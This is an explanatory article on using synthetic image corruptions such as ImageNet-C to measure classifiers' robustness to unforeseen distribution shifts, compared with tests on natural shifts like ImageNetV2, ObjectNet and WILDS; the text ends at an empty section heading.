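# Synthetic corruptions as a test of robustness to unforeseen distribution shifts

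## Preparing a model for changes nobody has foreseen

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. To make an image classifier, developers supply many photographs, each with its correct label, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Once in use, the model receives inputs unlike those examples, such as photographs taken with other cameras, in other weather or in other places. Researchers call this difference between training data and later inputs a *distribution shift*. An *unforeseen shift* is one that the developers did not anticipate, and so neither trained nor tested the model for. Nobody can collect test data for a shift that nobody has thought of, so researchers instead distort existing labelled inputs by algorithm, with noise, blur or simulated fog, and count how often the model still gives the right answer. These distortions are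 *synthetic corruptions*. Researchers disagree about how strongly a good score on them indicates that a model will handle other shifts.

### The reach of ordinary test accuracy

A distribution here means all the inputs a data source would produce, with their correct labels and how often each occurs. Developers normally take one large sample from a source, train on most of it and hold the rest back as a test set. Because both parts come from the same distribution, the share of correct answers on the test set is a good estimate of how the model will do on further inputs from that source. When the test inputs are undistorted, this share is the model's *clean accuracy*.

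Much of the work on synthetic corruptions starts from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs dating from 2009. The full collection has 21,841 categories, but researchers usually train and compare classifiers on a 1,000-category version from a 2012 competition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses this version because many trained classifiers are already available for it.

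The classical mathematical guarantees have the same limit as the test score. Theorems from the 1980s show that a learner with enough examples will probably make few errors on new ones, provided they come from the same distribution. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) illustrate this limit in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Suppose every training photograph of a cat or a dog happens to have a red pixel in its top-left corner. One rule that fits the data names the animal correctly whatever the pixel's color. Another names it correctly when the pixel is red and incorrectly when it is yellow. The two rules agree on every photograph from the original source, including those held back for testing, but disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel in that corner.

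Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody seriously expects a working classifier to fail over one pixel, but they object that the old theorems cannot explain why it doesn't. Classifiers do fail in more realistic cases. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could distinguish the students from the sick men almost perfectly. But the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and exercise, and the healthy and sick men who would take the test were unlikely to differ in the same way.

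The textbook classes this as an extreme case of *covariate shift*, probably the most widely studied kind of distribution shift. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Statisticians call inputs "covariates". In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. Formally, P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of label y given input x, stays the same.

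A hypothetical traffic camera uses a classifier to tell trucks from cars. The classifier is right on 98% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones. Of the images the developers collected, 90% are clear and 10% are foggy, so test accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2%. The operator then moves the camera to a valley where half the images are foggy. Accuracy falls to 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 = 79%, although the model is the same and fog doesn't change which vehicles count as trucks.

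A developer who knew about the valley could have calculated the 79% beforehand from the old test set by weighting each foggy image by 5 (0.5 / 0.1) and each clear image by 5/9 (0.5 / 0.9). This method, called importance weighting, requires some foggy images. If the original data had contained none, the test score would have been 98%, calculating the weight for fog would have required dividing by zero, and no calculation on the old data could have revealed the drop.

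Other shifts change the labels. In *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change, as when a disease becomes more common. In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. No model can be prepared for unlimited changes in labels. If every cat were renamed "dog" and every dog "cat", nothing in the photographs would reveal the change. Preparation therefore requires some assumption about how the new data relate to the old. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the theory of distribution shift as a way to state, test and exploit such assumptions, rather than a search for an algorithm that withstands every shift.

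Synthetic corruptions are covariate shifts by construction. If fog is added to a picture of a truck, the correct label is still "truck", at least while a person could still make out the truck, so the tester doesn't need to relabel the images.

### Shifts that fit on a list

Engineers can name many shifts in advance and test a model against each one. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to Tesla about nine crashes in reduced visibility that involved Full Self-Driving, the company's camera-based partial automation system. In the letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common conditions, and asks for the system's detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. The investigation has not established the alleged defect, a failure to recognise degraded visibility and warn the driver.

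Developers can make a similar list for medical imaging. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats the hospital as one attribute of a medical image, alongside the diagnosis. A model trained on images from several hospitals may later be used in another, where the equipment stains cell samples differently. Its developers can know in advance that the staining may change, even if they cannot know what the new stain will look like.

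A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 was harder to prepare for, even though Waymo had designed its self-driving cars there to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. The power failed across nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested a confirmation check first, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars responded late and added to the congestion. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and mentions no misread signals. If the company's account is right, it had prepared for a dark signal but not for thousands of them at once, and testing on corrupted images of traffic lights would not have exposed the weakness.

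### Why a test cannot reach the unforeseen

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) broadly defines *robustness* as a model's ability to maintain its performance and reliability under a variety of conditions. Robustness to a known condition is straightforward to measure by gathering or producing inputs of that kind and counting the errors. This procedure does not work for unforeseen shifts, because somebody has to describe a shift to build a test for it, and developers can then prepare for it.

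*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of the training examples. For instance, a photograph, its mirror image and several crops of it all go into the training set under one label, and the model learns to give them the same answer. Developers can also add noise or fog to the copies. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) point out in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that anyone who knows the test corruptions can trivially adapt to the test by applying them to the training set. The model then copes better with those corruptions, but its higher score is no longer evidence of how well it would cope with others.

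In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced the widely used test set ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) ask researchers not to train on its corruptions and to say so if they have. Keeping the corruptions secret would be a stricter way to test developers on changes they had not foreseen, but the tester would still have had to think of those changes. Ordinary test accuracy is measured on a random sample from the population of interest, and nobody can draw a random sample of changes that nobody has thought of. Mintun and colleagues want a model that withstands any valid corruption, including those absent from every existing benchmark, but accept that researchers can only estimate this from the model's errors on a representative set.

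Research on deliberate attacks faces a similar difficulty but measures a different quantity. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the *corruption robustness* of a model f as the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over a set of corruptions c, weighting each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Every model is tested on the same corruptions. *Adversarial robustness* is a worst case, the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all changes δ below a small size limit. An attacker searches for the change that makes this particular model fail, and often finds one that no human would notice. If a classifier withstands 99 of 100 possible slight alterations of a photograph, its average-case score on that photograph is 99% and its worst-case score is zero.

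Attackers also change their methods, so defenders must prepare for attacks their models were not trained on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested the defences of the time against kinds of attack absent from their training and found that they gave little protection.

### Three assumptions behind a corruption score

A model's robustness to unforeseen shifts can only be inferred. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) argues that the better a model performs on one unseen distribution, the better one can expect it to withstand other potential shifts. The unseen distribution is usually artificial because collecting varied real data takes considerable resources, as Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*.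 An algorithm, by contrast, can add fog to any photograph that already has a label. Inferring robustness to unforeseen shifts from a model's score on such data requires three assumptions.

The *novelty assumption* is that training did not include the test corruptions or similar ones. If it did, a high score may only reflect practice. The assumption fails if developers used augmentations that resemble the test, or if the training data already contained the corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that the second case has become normal with *web-scale training*, which uses hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the internet with little filtering. Such collections already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Practice on fog is good preparation for real fog, but it makes a model's score on fog weaker evidence of how the model will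 handle other changes.

The *coverage assumption* is that the corruption family (the set of corruption types in a benchmark) represents the shifts that matter in use. This would be false if the changes that harm a model's performance in practice were mostly of another kind, such as unfamiliar types of object or differently composed scenes. In *Larger is not Better*, a survey of the field, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) call for corruption tests to become standard practice but concede that ImageNet-C has too few corruption types to represent all real-world variation.

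The last link is the *common-robustness assumption*, that a model which withstands some shifts tends to withstand others. It would be false if robustness to each kind of shift were separate, so that improving a model's robustness to noise did not reduce its errors on blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite some early evidence against the assumption, a 2016 experiment by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which further training on one type of blur was not enough to make a network withstand other types.

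There is still a theoretical reason to expect robustness to some shifts to carry over to others. Aaronson and colleagues prove that if the correct rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features of the input, and those features keep the same distribution, a learned rule that fits enough training examples stays accurate however much everything else changes. The number of examples needed grows roughly as (d + k log n)/ε, where n is the total number of features, k is the most that a rule may use, ε is the error rate to be tolerated and d measures how flexible the rules are. For example, a classifier that identified animals by outline alone would withstand simultaneous changes of colour, texture and background, but the theorem would not cover a new camera angle, which changes the outlines. Robustness should therefore carry over between shifts that don't affect the features a model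 uses, but may not extend to other shifts. Developers of large neural networks seldom know which features their models use.

The assumptions are not independent. If a benchmark contained every shift that matters, the other two assumptions would be unnecessary, because no important shift would be unforeseen and developers could train and test on them all. If robustness to one shift always carried over to the rest, testing on a single new corruption would be enough.

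Disagreements about how to test robustness are mostly about these assumptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich rely on all three. Their request about training is meant to preserve novelty, but they rely most on coverage, arguing that progress on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". Taori and colleagues dispute both coverage and common robustness. They found that robustness to current synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to *natural shifts*, which are those found in unmodified photographs, and they call for more tests on such photographs.

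Wiles and colleagues also found evidence against common robustness, since the best training methods in their experiments varied across datasets and shifts. They recommend defining the important shifts first and then testing for those. A developer may be able to judge whether such tests cover the shifts that matter for a particular use, but the tests will not cover a shift that nobody has named.

Li and colleagues care most about novelty. They build distortions so artificial that even web-scale collections should hardly contain them, for instance by rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. Ordinary cameras don't produce such images, so the test covers few of the changes a model will actually meet in use. Its value for predicting behaviour in use depends almost entirely on common robustness, the assumption that robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. This is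 the assumption that Taori and Wiles and their colleagues have most reason to doubt.

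## The case for synthetic corruptions

ImageNet-C, the most widely used robustness test for image classifiers, contains images with familiar photographic distortions, such as grain, blur, frost and heavy compression. Most of the arguments for it are practical. The first is that testers can make such images easily.

### What testers gain by distorting existing images

Researchers don't need to pay for new labels when they distort images that are already labelled. To test a classifier on 50,000 real foggy photographs in 1,000 categories, they would have to find the photographs and pay people to label them. A distorted image can keep its label only if the object stays recognisable. Mu and Gilmer (2019) required this of every distortion in *MNIST-C*, a corrupted version of a standard collection of handwritten digits, and checked it by eye. They also looked at the digits that a simple classifier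 got wrong and found that people could easily read most of them.

Distorting images artificially also isolates the cause of a drop in accuracy. If a classifier does worse on photographs from a foggy town than on its original test set, the fog may be responsible, but so may unfamiliar vehicles, a different camera or careless labelling. If a tester runs the same photographs with and without artificial fog, only the fog differs. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies this method to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, by distorting the image and keeping the question and answer format the same. It also tests the models with no image, to measure how much they rely on it. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the questions in a general test correctly with clean images and 42.0% with none, so a distortion that lowered its score by 48 points would leave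 it doing about as well as with no image.

The tester can also choose how strong a distortion is, a setting called its *severity*. The thickness of real fog depends on the weather, but a tester can thicken artificial fog step by step to find the point at which a classifier starts to fail. Choosing the steps takes judgement. For *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer set each distortion at a level that caused errors in the networks of the time but left the digit legible. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) uses a more neutral method for its six new distortions, which imitate faults in sensors and transmission. It sets their levels by measuring how far the distorted images differ from the originals, before any model is run. Dead pixels, for example, affect 1% of the image at severity 1 and 22% at severity 5. Even so, severity 5 of the new distortions was often harsher than severity 5 of the older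 ones the paper borrowed.

Severity numbers therefore rank versions of the same distortion, but two different distortions with the same number may not be equally hard. Saxena and colleagues found large mismatches between severity and difficulty. Averaged over nine models, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while the mildest "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1.

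Another advantage is that everyone can run the same test. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed public dataset so that researchers could not change the test or report only the corruptions on which their own method did well. Noise and fog involve random choices, so two laboratories that each generated their own would test on slightly different images. Under the benchmark's instructions, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, researchers download the stored files instead. Mu and Gilmer contrast this stability with research on deliberate attacks, where researchers kept refuting published robustness figures by finding stronger attacks. Those figures describe the worst case, so a better attack can lower them, whereas a model's average score on fixed files stays the same.

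The tester also doesn't need access to the inside of the model. *BRUCE* (2026) tests scientific reasoning about images in seven vision-language models, including the commercial systems Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It distorts the images, for instance by rotating them 5 to 20 degrees, then submits identical files to each commercial system through its ordinary API.

### Human vision as the standard

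These conveniences matter only if the distorted images are still recognisable, and people recognise them well. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) compared human observers with three networks trained on ImageNet, using twelve kinds of distortion. The networks' accuracy fell quickly as the distortions grew stronger, while the people stayed accurate on all twelve. The paper concluded that good performance on many distortions at once is possible in principle.

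Huber (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested whether people owe this ability to years of seeing rain, dusk and dirty windows. The study included 146 children aged 4 to 15. Those aged 4 to 6 were already remarkably robust and did better on distorted images than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Huber also estimated how many images a child has seen by a given age, and concluded that accumulated experience of distorted images is unlikely to explain the result. As a more everyday example, Hendrycks and Dietterich say that people have no trouble with a new Instagram filter.

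The human results suggest that a classifier's failure on these images is a defect in the classifier, because the images still contain the information needed for the right answer. They are weaker evidence that robustness in networks is general. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, networks trained on one distortion handled that distortion perfectly but still failed on others. A high score on one type of noise may therefore show very little about how a network responds to blur or snow.

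### Why variety matters

Hendrycks and Dietterich try to solve this problem by testing on many types of corruption. Speech researchers had long tested their systems on noisy recordings, but Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a much wider range of distortions for images. Their claim that progress on ImageNet-C indicates general gains depends on this range, because a trick that helps with one type of corruption will barely raise the average and may lower it.

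They tried one such trick themselves, running a standard noise-removal algorithm on every image before classification. Their network's overall corruption score got worse, rising from 76.7% to 82.1% (lower is better). They think the algorithm smoothed away fine detail in images that contained no noise, which outweighed the gains on images that did. The same algorithm might have appeared to improve robustness if the test had contained only noise.

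Mu and Gilmer found another narrow remedy when they tested three networks trained to withstand deliberate attacks on images of digits. On the *MNIST-C* distortions, these networks made between 2.1 and 2.4 times as many errors as an ordinary network. Nearly all pixels in the digit images are black or white, and earlier research had shown that one of the networks learned to round each pixel to whichever was closer. Rounding removes the tiny changes that attackers are usually allowed to make, but not a stripe or fog.

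Both cases support using a varied test to catch narrow remedies. The central claim also needs the common-robustness assumption, which failed remedies cannot confirm.

### How ImageNet-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote 15 distortion algorithms, in four groups, for the 50,000 validation images in the 1,000-category version of ImageNet. Developers use these images to measure clean accuracy, not for training.

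| Group | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; random variation in the light reaching the sensor; errors in stored bits |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus; a frosted window; a fast-moving camera; a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow; ice on the lens; fog; stronger or weaker daylight |
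| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Flat or harsh lighting; stretching of small regions; enlargement of a small image; lossy compression |

Each algorithm has five severities, which makes 75 distorted copies of the whole validation set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also added variation within a severity where they could, for example by giving each photograph its own fog cloud. They stored the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. To run the test, a researcher runs a trained classifier on all 75 copies and records how often its top prediction is wrong on each.

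Testing on millions of images takes time, so there are smaller editions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same approach to images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. Many researchers use it, but Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned in an early draft of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, that results on images this small had not predicted robustness on larger ones.

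### Two summary scores and two conclusions

The 75 error rates need a summary, and a plain average would mix easy corruptions with hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare every classifier with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Let E(f, c) be the error rate of classifier f on corruption type c, averaged over the five severities. The *corruption error* is

CE(f, c) = E(f, c) / E(AlexNet, c).

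The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Researchers usually give it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on every image, distorted or not. To measure how much the distortion itself costs, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's error on clean images before dividing:

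Relative CE(f, c) = [E(f, c) − E(f, clean)] / [E(AlexNet, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

The average of the 15 values is the relative mCE.

They applied both scores to ResNet-50, a network from 2015 that was still a common standard of comparison. On clean images, AlexNet was wrong 43.5% of the time and ResNet-50 23.9%. With Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rose to 88.6%. ResNet-50's corruption error for this noise was 80%, so it was wrong on about 71% of the noisy images (0.80 × 88.6). The noise therefore added 47 points to ResNet-50's error and 45 to AlexNet's. Dividing 47 by 45 gives the published relative score of 104%.

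The table below repeats the calculation for two other corruptions and for all 15 together. The ResNet-50 error rates come from multiplying rounded scores, so they are approximate.

| Images | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 corruption error | ResNet-50 relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5 | 23.9 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |
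| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |
| Average of all 15 types | 78.9 | 61 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 is much more robust than AlexNet by mCE (76.7 against 100) but slightly less robust by relative mCE (105.0 against 100). Its error was 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and about 18 points lower on corrupted images. It kept most of its lead, so its mCE is well below 100, but it lost a little, so its relative mCE is above 100. For any single corruption, the corruption error is below 100 if the newer network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the distorted images, and the relative score is above 100 if its lead is smaller there than on clean images.

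Hendrycks and Dietterich put more weight on the relative score. They concluded that networks had become more accurate from AlexNet to ResNet, but that their robustness "in itself" had barely changed. That is reasonable if the question is whether networks had become less sensitive to distortion. But someone choosing a classifier for a foggy road should prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes in fog, regardless of how much its accuracy drops from clear air to fog.

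The relative score can also mislead when read alone. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and distorted images, so its relative score would be a perfect zero, even though its mCE would be about 129.

Other networks in the same study did better than ResNet-50 on both measures. ResNeXt-50, a later variant, had a clean error only one point lower (22.9%), but an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6%) but better corruption scores (73.4 and 92.8). Larger versions of both designs did better still. These differences in robustness were not apparent from clean error, and Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that corruption robustness may therefore be a better measure of future progress than clean accuracy.

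### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

Hendrycks and Dietterich's draft ruled out training on any of the 75 test corruptions, but the final version only discourages it and asks researchers to disclose it. Researchers may use any other training data, the usual cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. Uniform noise looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test, so it is unclear how similar a training distortion may be to a test corruption.

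Developers also have to choose between versions of a method while they are building it. If they kept whichever version scored best on ImageNet-C, they would be fitting the method to the test without ever training on its images. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for this purpose, one for each group:

- speckle noise, which tends to be stronger where the image is brighter
- Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours
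- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens
- saturation, which makes the colours stronger or weaker.

Developers can tune a method on these four and keep the other 15 for the final test.

An experiment by Mu and Gilmer shows how much the rule matters. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on 31 distortions. Trained without distorted images, it averaged 90.4% accuracy. After further training on all 31 distortions, it averaged 98.0%. They then trained it on 30 distortions at a time and tested it on the one left out, and the average was only 91.7%. Leaving the test distortion out of training thus reduced the gain from 7.6 points to 1.3.

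The same result counts against the argument from variety. Training on thirty diverse distortions gave the network almost no robustness to a thirty-first. The network was small and the task simple, and robustness gained by training directly on distortions may carry over less well than robustness that comes from a better design. Still, the experiment shows that variety in a set of distortions does not guarantee that gains on them will extend to others.

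### ImageNet-P and unstable answers

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released a companion test, ImageNet-P, which measures whether a classifier's predictions stay the same when an image changes slightly. A classifier that labels one frame of a video "toucan" and the next, almost identical frame "pelican" is hard to trust, whichever answer is right. ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a short sequence of more than 30 frames, with a slight change at each step, such as sliding the picture one pixel to the side. It uses ten kinds of change, including rotation, scaling, snow and brightness.

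The *flip probability* is the share of steps between frames at which the classifier's top answer changes. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 steps, so a classifier that changes its answer three times has a flip probability of 10%. Noise frames have no natural order, so researchers compare each one with the clean original instead. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer at 15.6% of steps when the scale of the image changed. As with corruption error, researchers divide each result by AlexNet's and average over the ten kinds of change. ResNet-50 scored 58.0 on this measure, against 100 for AlexNet.

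The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that gave the same wrong answer throughout would have a flip probability of zero. ImageNet-P can therefore supplement ImageNet-C but not replace it.

### From the first scores to current use

Later training methods have improved on the first ImageNet-C scores. The leaderboard copied by Ecosyste.ms lists several that train the same ResNet-50 network on the same ImageNet photographs. The best combined two kinds of data augmentation and reduced mCE from 76.7 to 53.6, while clean error stayed almost the same (24.2%, against 23.85% for the baseline). The more closely the augmentations resemble the test corruptions, the less such a gain reflects general robustness.

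Large modern models have improved much more. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes an image model from Meta, reports an mCE of 19.6. That implies that the model's error rate rises from 11.6% on clean images to very roughly 15% on corrupted ones, whereas ResNet-50's rose from 24% to 61%. The comparison is not exact, because DINOv3 is far larger, processed higher-resolution images and was trained on a much bigger dataset, which may have contained similar distortions. But the finding that better networks are no less sensitive to corruption clearly applies to the networks of 2012 to 2015, not to today's.

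The scores still separate models with similar accuracy on clean images. In the same comparison, EVA-CLIP classified 87.9% of clean images correctly and DINOv3 88.4%, but their mCEs were 33.0 and 19.6.

Researchers in 2026 routinely use the benchmark and related ones, and for more than classification. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests a training method on ImageNet-C, two of its successors and corrupted versions of five other collections, including street scenes in which a model must label every pixel. The paper created several of these sets by running distortion algorithms on images that already had labels. *uTHCD-C* (2026) likewise applies ten types of corruption, at five severities, to images of handwritten Tamil characters.

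ImageNet-C is also used to evaluate *test-time adaptation*, in which a model keeps adjusting itself to the images it receives in use. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) treats it and the two CIFAR editions as the field's standard benchmarks. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, use it to study when to ask a person for a correct label during adaptation. In one version of their test, the model is reset to its original state whenever the corruption type changes, and in another it keeps adapting. Hendrycks and Dietterich originally designed ImageNet-C for networks that had finished training. An adapting model learns from the corrupted images during the test, so the corruption is new to it only at the start.

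Wide use has made results on the benchmark less comparable, which weakens one of its advantages. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which tries to predict a network's mCE from its internal settings, replaces AlexNet with a ResNet-18 as the reference network. It also averages over 19 corruption types, including the four meant for validation. *uTHCD-C* uses yet another reference network. *ODF-Net* (2026) doesn't divide by a reference network's error. It calls the plain average error "mCE" and warns readers in a footnote not to compare it with normalised scores. By that definition, the same ResNet-50 predictions on ImageNet-C would give an mCE of about 61 instead of 76.7.

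## The case for shifts found in real data

ImageNet-C's 15 algorithms alter the pixels that a camera recorded, so they can't show the back of a chair photographed from the front or move the chair from the living room to the kitchen. Many real changes are of this kind. A classifier in a new place may encounter different types of object, scenes, angles and lighting all at once. Taori and colleagues point out that nobody can define such changes precisely, because nobody created them, but want researchers to test on unaltered photographs because classifiers still have to cope with these changes.

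In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) value synthetic shifts for controlled experiments but also warn that robustness to them may not carry over to real shifts. They cite a training method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

A test on real data also needs less inference. If a model identifies animals well in pictures from cameras that weren't in its training data, ecologists have direct evidence of how it will do on the next new camera, and don't have to guess from its score on images with added noise and blur.

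### Remaking ImageNet's test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid a shift by building a second ImageNet test set as much like the first as they could. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original project had used, for photographs from a similar period. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 candidates for a category and picked those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained some of the original test images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. For each category they drew ten new photographs with selection frequencies matching those of the original images. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

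Classifiers did markedly worse on it, by roughly 11 to 14 points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Their ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

Recht and colleagues could not identify what made the new photographs harder, but they showed how much the selection step matters. They made two more test sets from the same candidate pool. One used photographs with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and the other used the most frequently selected photographs in each category.

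| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| Most frequently selected | 93% | +2.1 |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions, yet the average accuracies span 14 points.

The matching itself may have gone wrong. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that a few judgements measure selection frequency only roughly. If seven out of ten workers pick a photograph, the true rate could be 60% or 80%. Raw Flickr results contain more poor matches than ImageNet, whose images had already passed a filter, so the lower rate is more likely for a new photograph. Matching the measured rates would then make the new set's images slightly harder. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that this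 analysis puts the real drop in accuracy at less than 3.6 points. If so, most of the drop in the best-known example of natural shift in image classification came from how the researchers picked the photographs.

### Household objects and video frames

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied how objects appear in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. The system randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations, and showed the instructions on the worker's phone, so a chair might end up on its side in a bathroom. The set has 50,000 photographs of 313 types of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

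On the 113 object classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet. In a preliminary check, people were right about 95% of the time. The dataset records the room, camera angle and object rotation for every photograph, so Barbu and colleagues could look for the causes of the drop. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between camera angles and 20 between rotations. When they kept only the favourable conditions, they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

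ObjectNet counts as a natural shift because nobody edited the pictures, but the scenes are staged. Koh and colleagues remark that its few fixed viewpoints differ from the angles people normally choose when taking photos.

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, looked for much smaller changes. Like the creators of ImageNet-P, they were concerned that a classifier's prediction may change between two nearly identical images, but they used real video. From each clip they took one frame and up to ten frames on either side, covering about 0.3 seconds each way. Because a camera can swing or a dog can turn its face into view even in that time, four people reviewed 71,660 pairs of frames and threw out the roughly one fifth that looked too different. An earlier test, *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), had no such review, so its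 smaller drops in accuracy may have come from frames that really did look different.

The two resulting sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, contain 3,139 groups of similar frames. A classifier gets credit for a group only if it is right on every frame, so one error in 20 frames counts as a failure. Across the models in the study, the median drop in accuracy from the original frame to the worst frame was 16 points in one set and 10 in the other. These are worst-case figures, so they are not directly comparable with average scores on ImageNet-C.

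Shankar and colleagues also considered whether video compression caused the drop in accuracy. If so, training on synthetic corruptions might have reduced it. They tested ImageNet classifiers trained with added noise, blur, contrast changes or JPEG compression. These classifiers lost a median of 15.6 and 16.6 points on the two sets, compared with 15.0 and 13.2 for classifiers without such training.

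### Wildlife cameras in new places

WILDS extends the approach beyond everyday photographs. Its ten datasets include tissue slides, satellite images, product reviews and computer code. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to divide the data into training and test sets that reflect how people use such models.

One dataset comes from camera traps, which ecologists leave in the wild to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They want to train a model on photographs from their existing cameras and use it on new ones. The dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, and the model must choose among 182 species. The training and test photographs come from different cameras, with different lighting, angles, backgrounds and vegetation. The species also appear in different proportions, so the shift is partly a label shift, which adding fog to existing photographs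 would not produce.

Plain accuracy would reward a model for recognising the commonest animals, so Koh and colleagues use a score called macro F1. For each species it combines two quantities. *Recall* is the share of that species' photographs that the model labels correctly, and *precision* is the share of the model's labels for that species that are right. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

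If a model finds half of the ocelots and is right about three quarters of the animals it labels as ocelots, its F1 score for ocelots is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6. The macro F1 score is the unweighted average over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

A standard network scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. Koh and colleagues had assigned cameras to the two groups at random, so neither group should be harder in itself, and they attribute the 16-point gap to the unfamiliar cameras. Of three training methods designed for distribution shifts, the best raised the score on the unfamiliar cameras only to 32.8, and the other two lowered it to 23.9 and 15.1.

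Koh and colleagues kept only datasets whose shifts caused a large drop in performance, so the ten in WILDS are not a fair sample of real shifts. They rejected a collection of driving photographs, for instance, because changes in weather, time and location did not substantially affect how well a model could list the kinds of object in view. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can do serious damage, but not how often they do. Researchers still use WILDS, and *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a warning sign for unreliable predictions on the WILDS datasets of online comments and product reviews.

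### Separating robustness from accuracy

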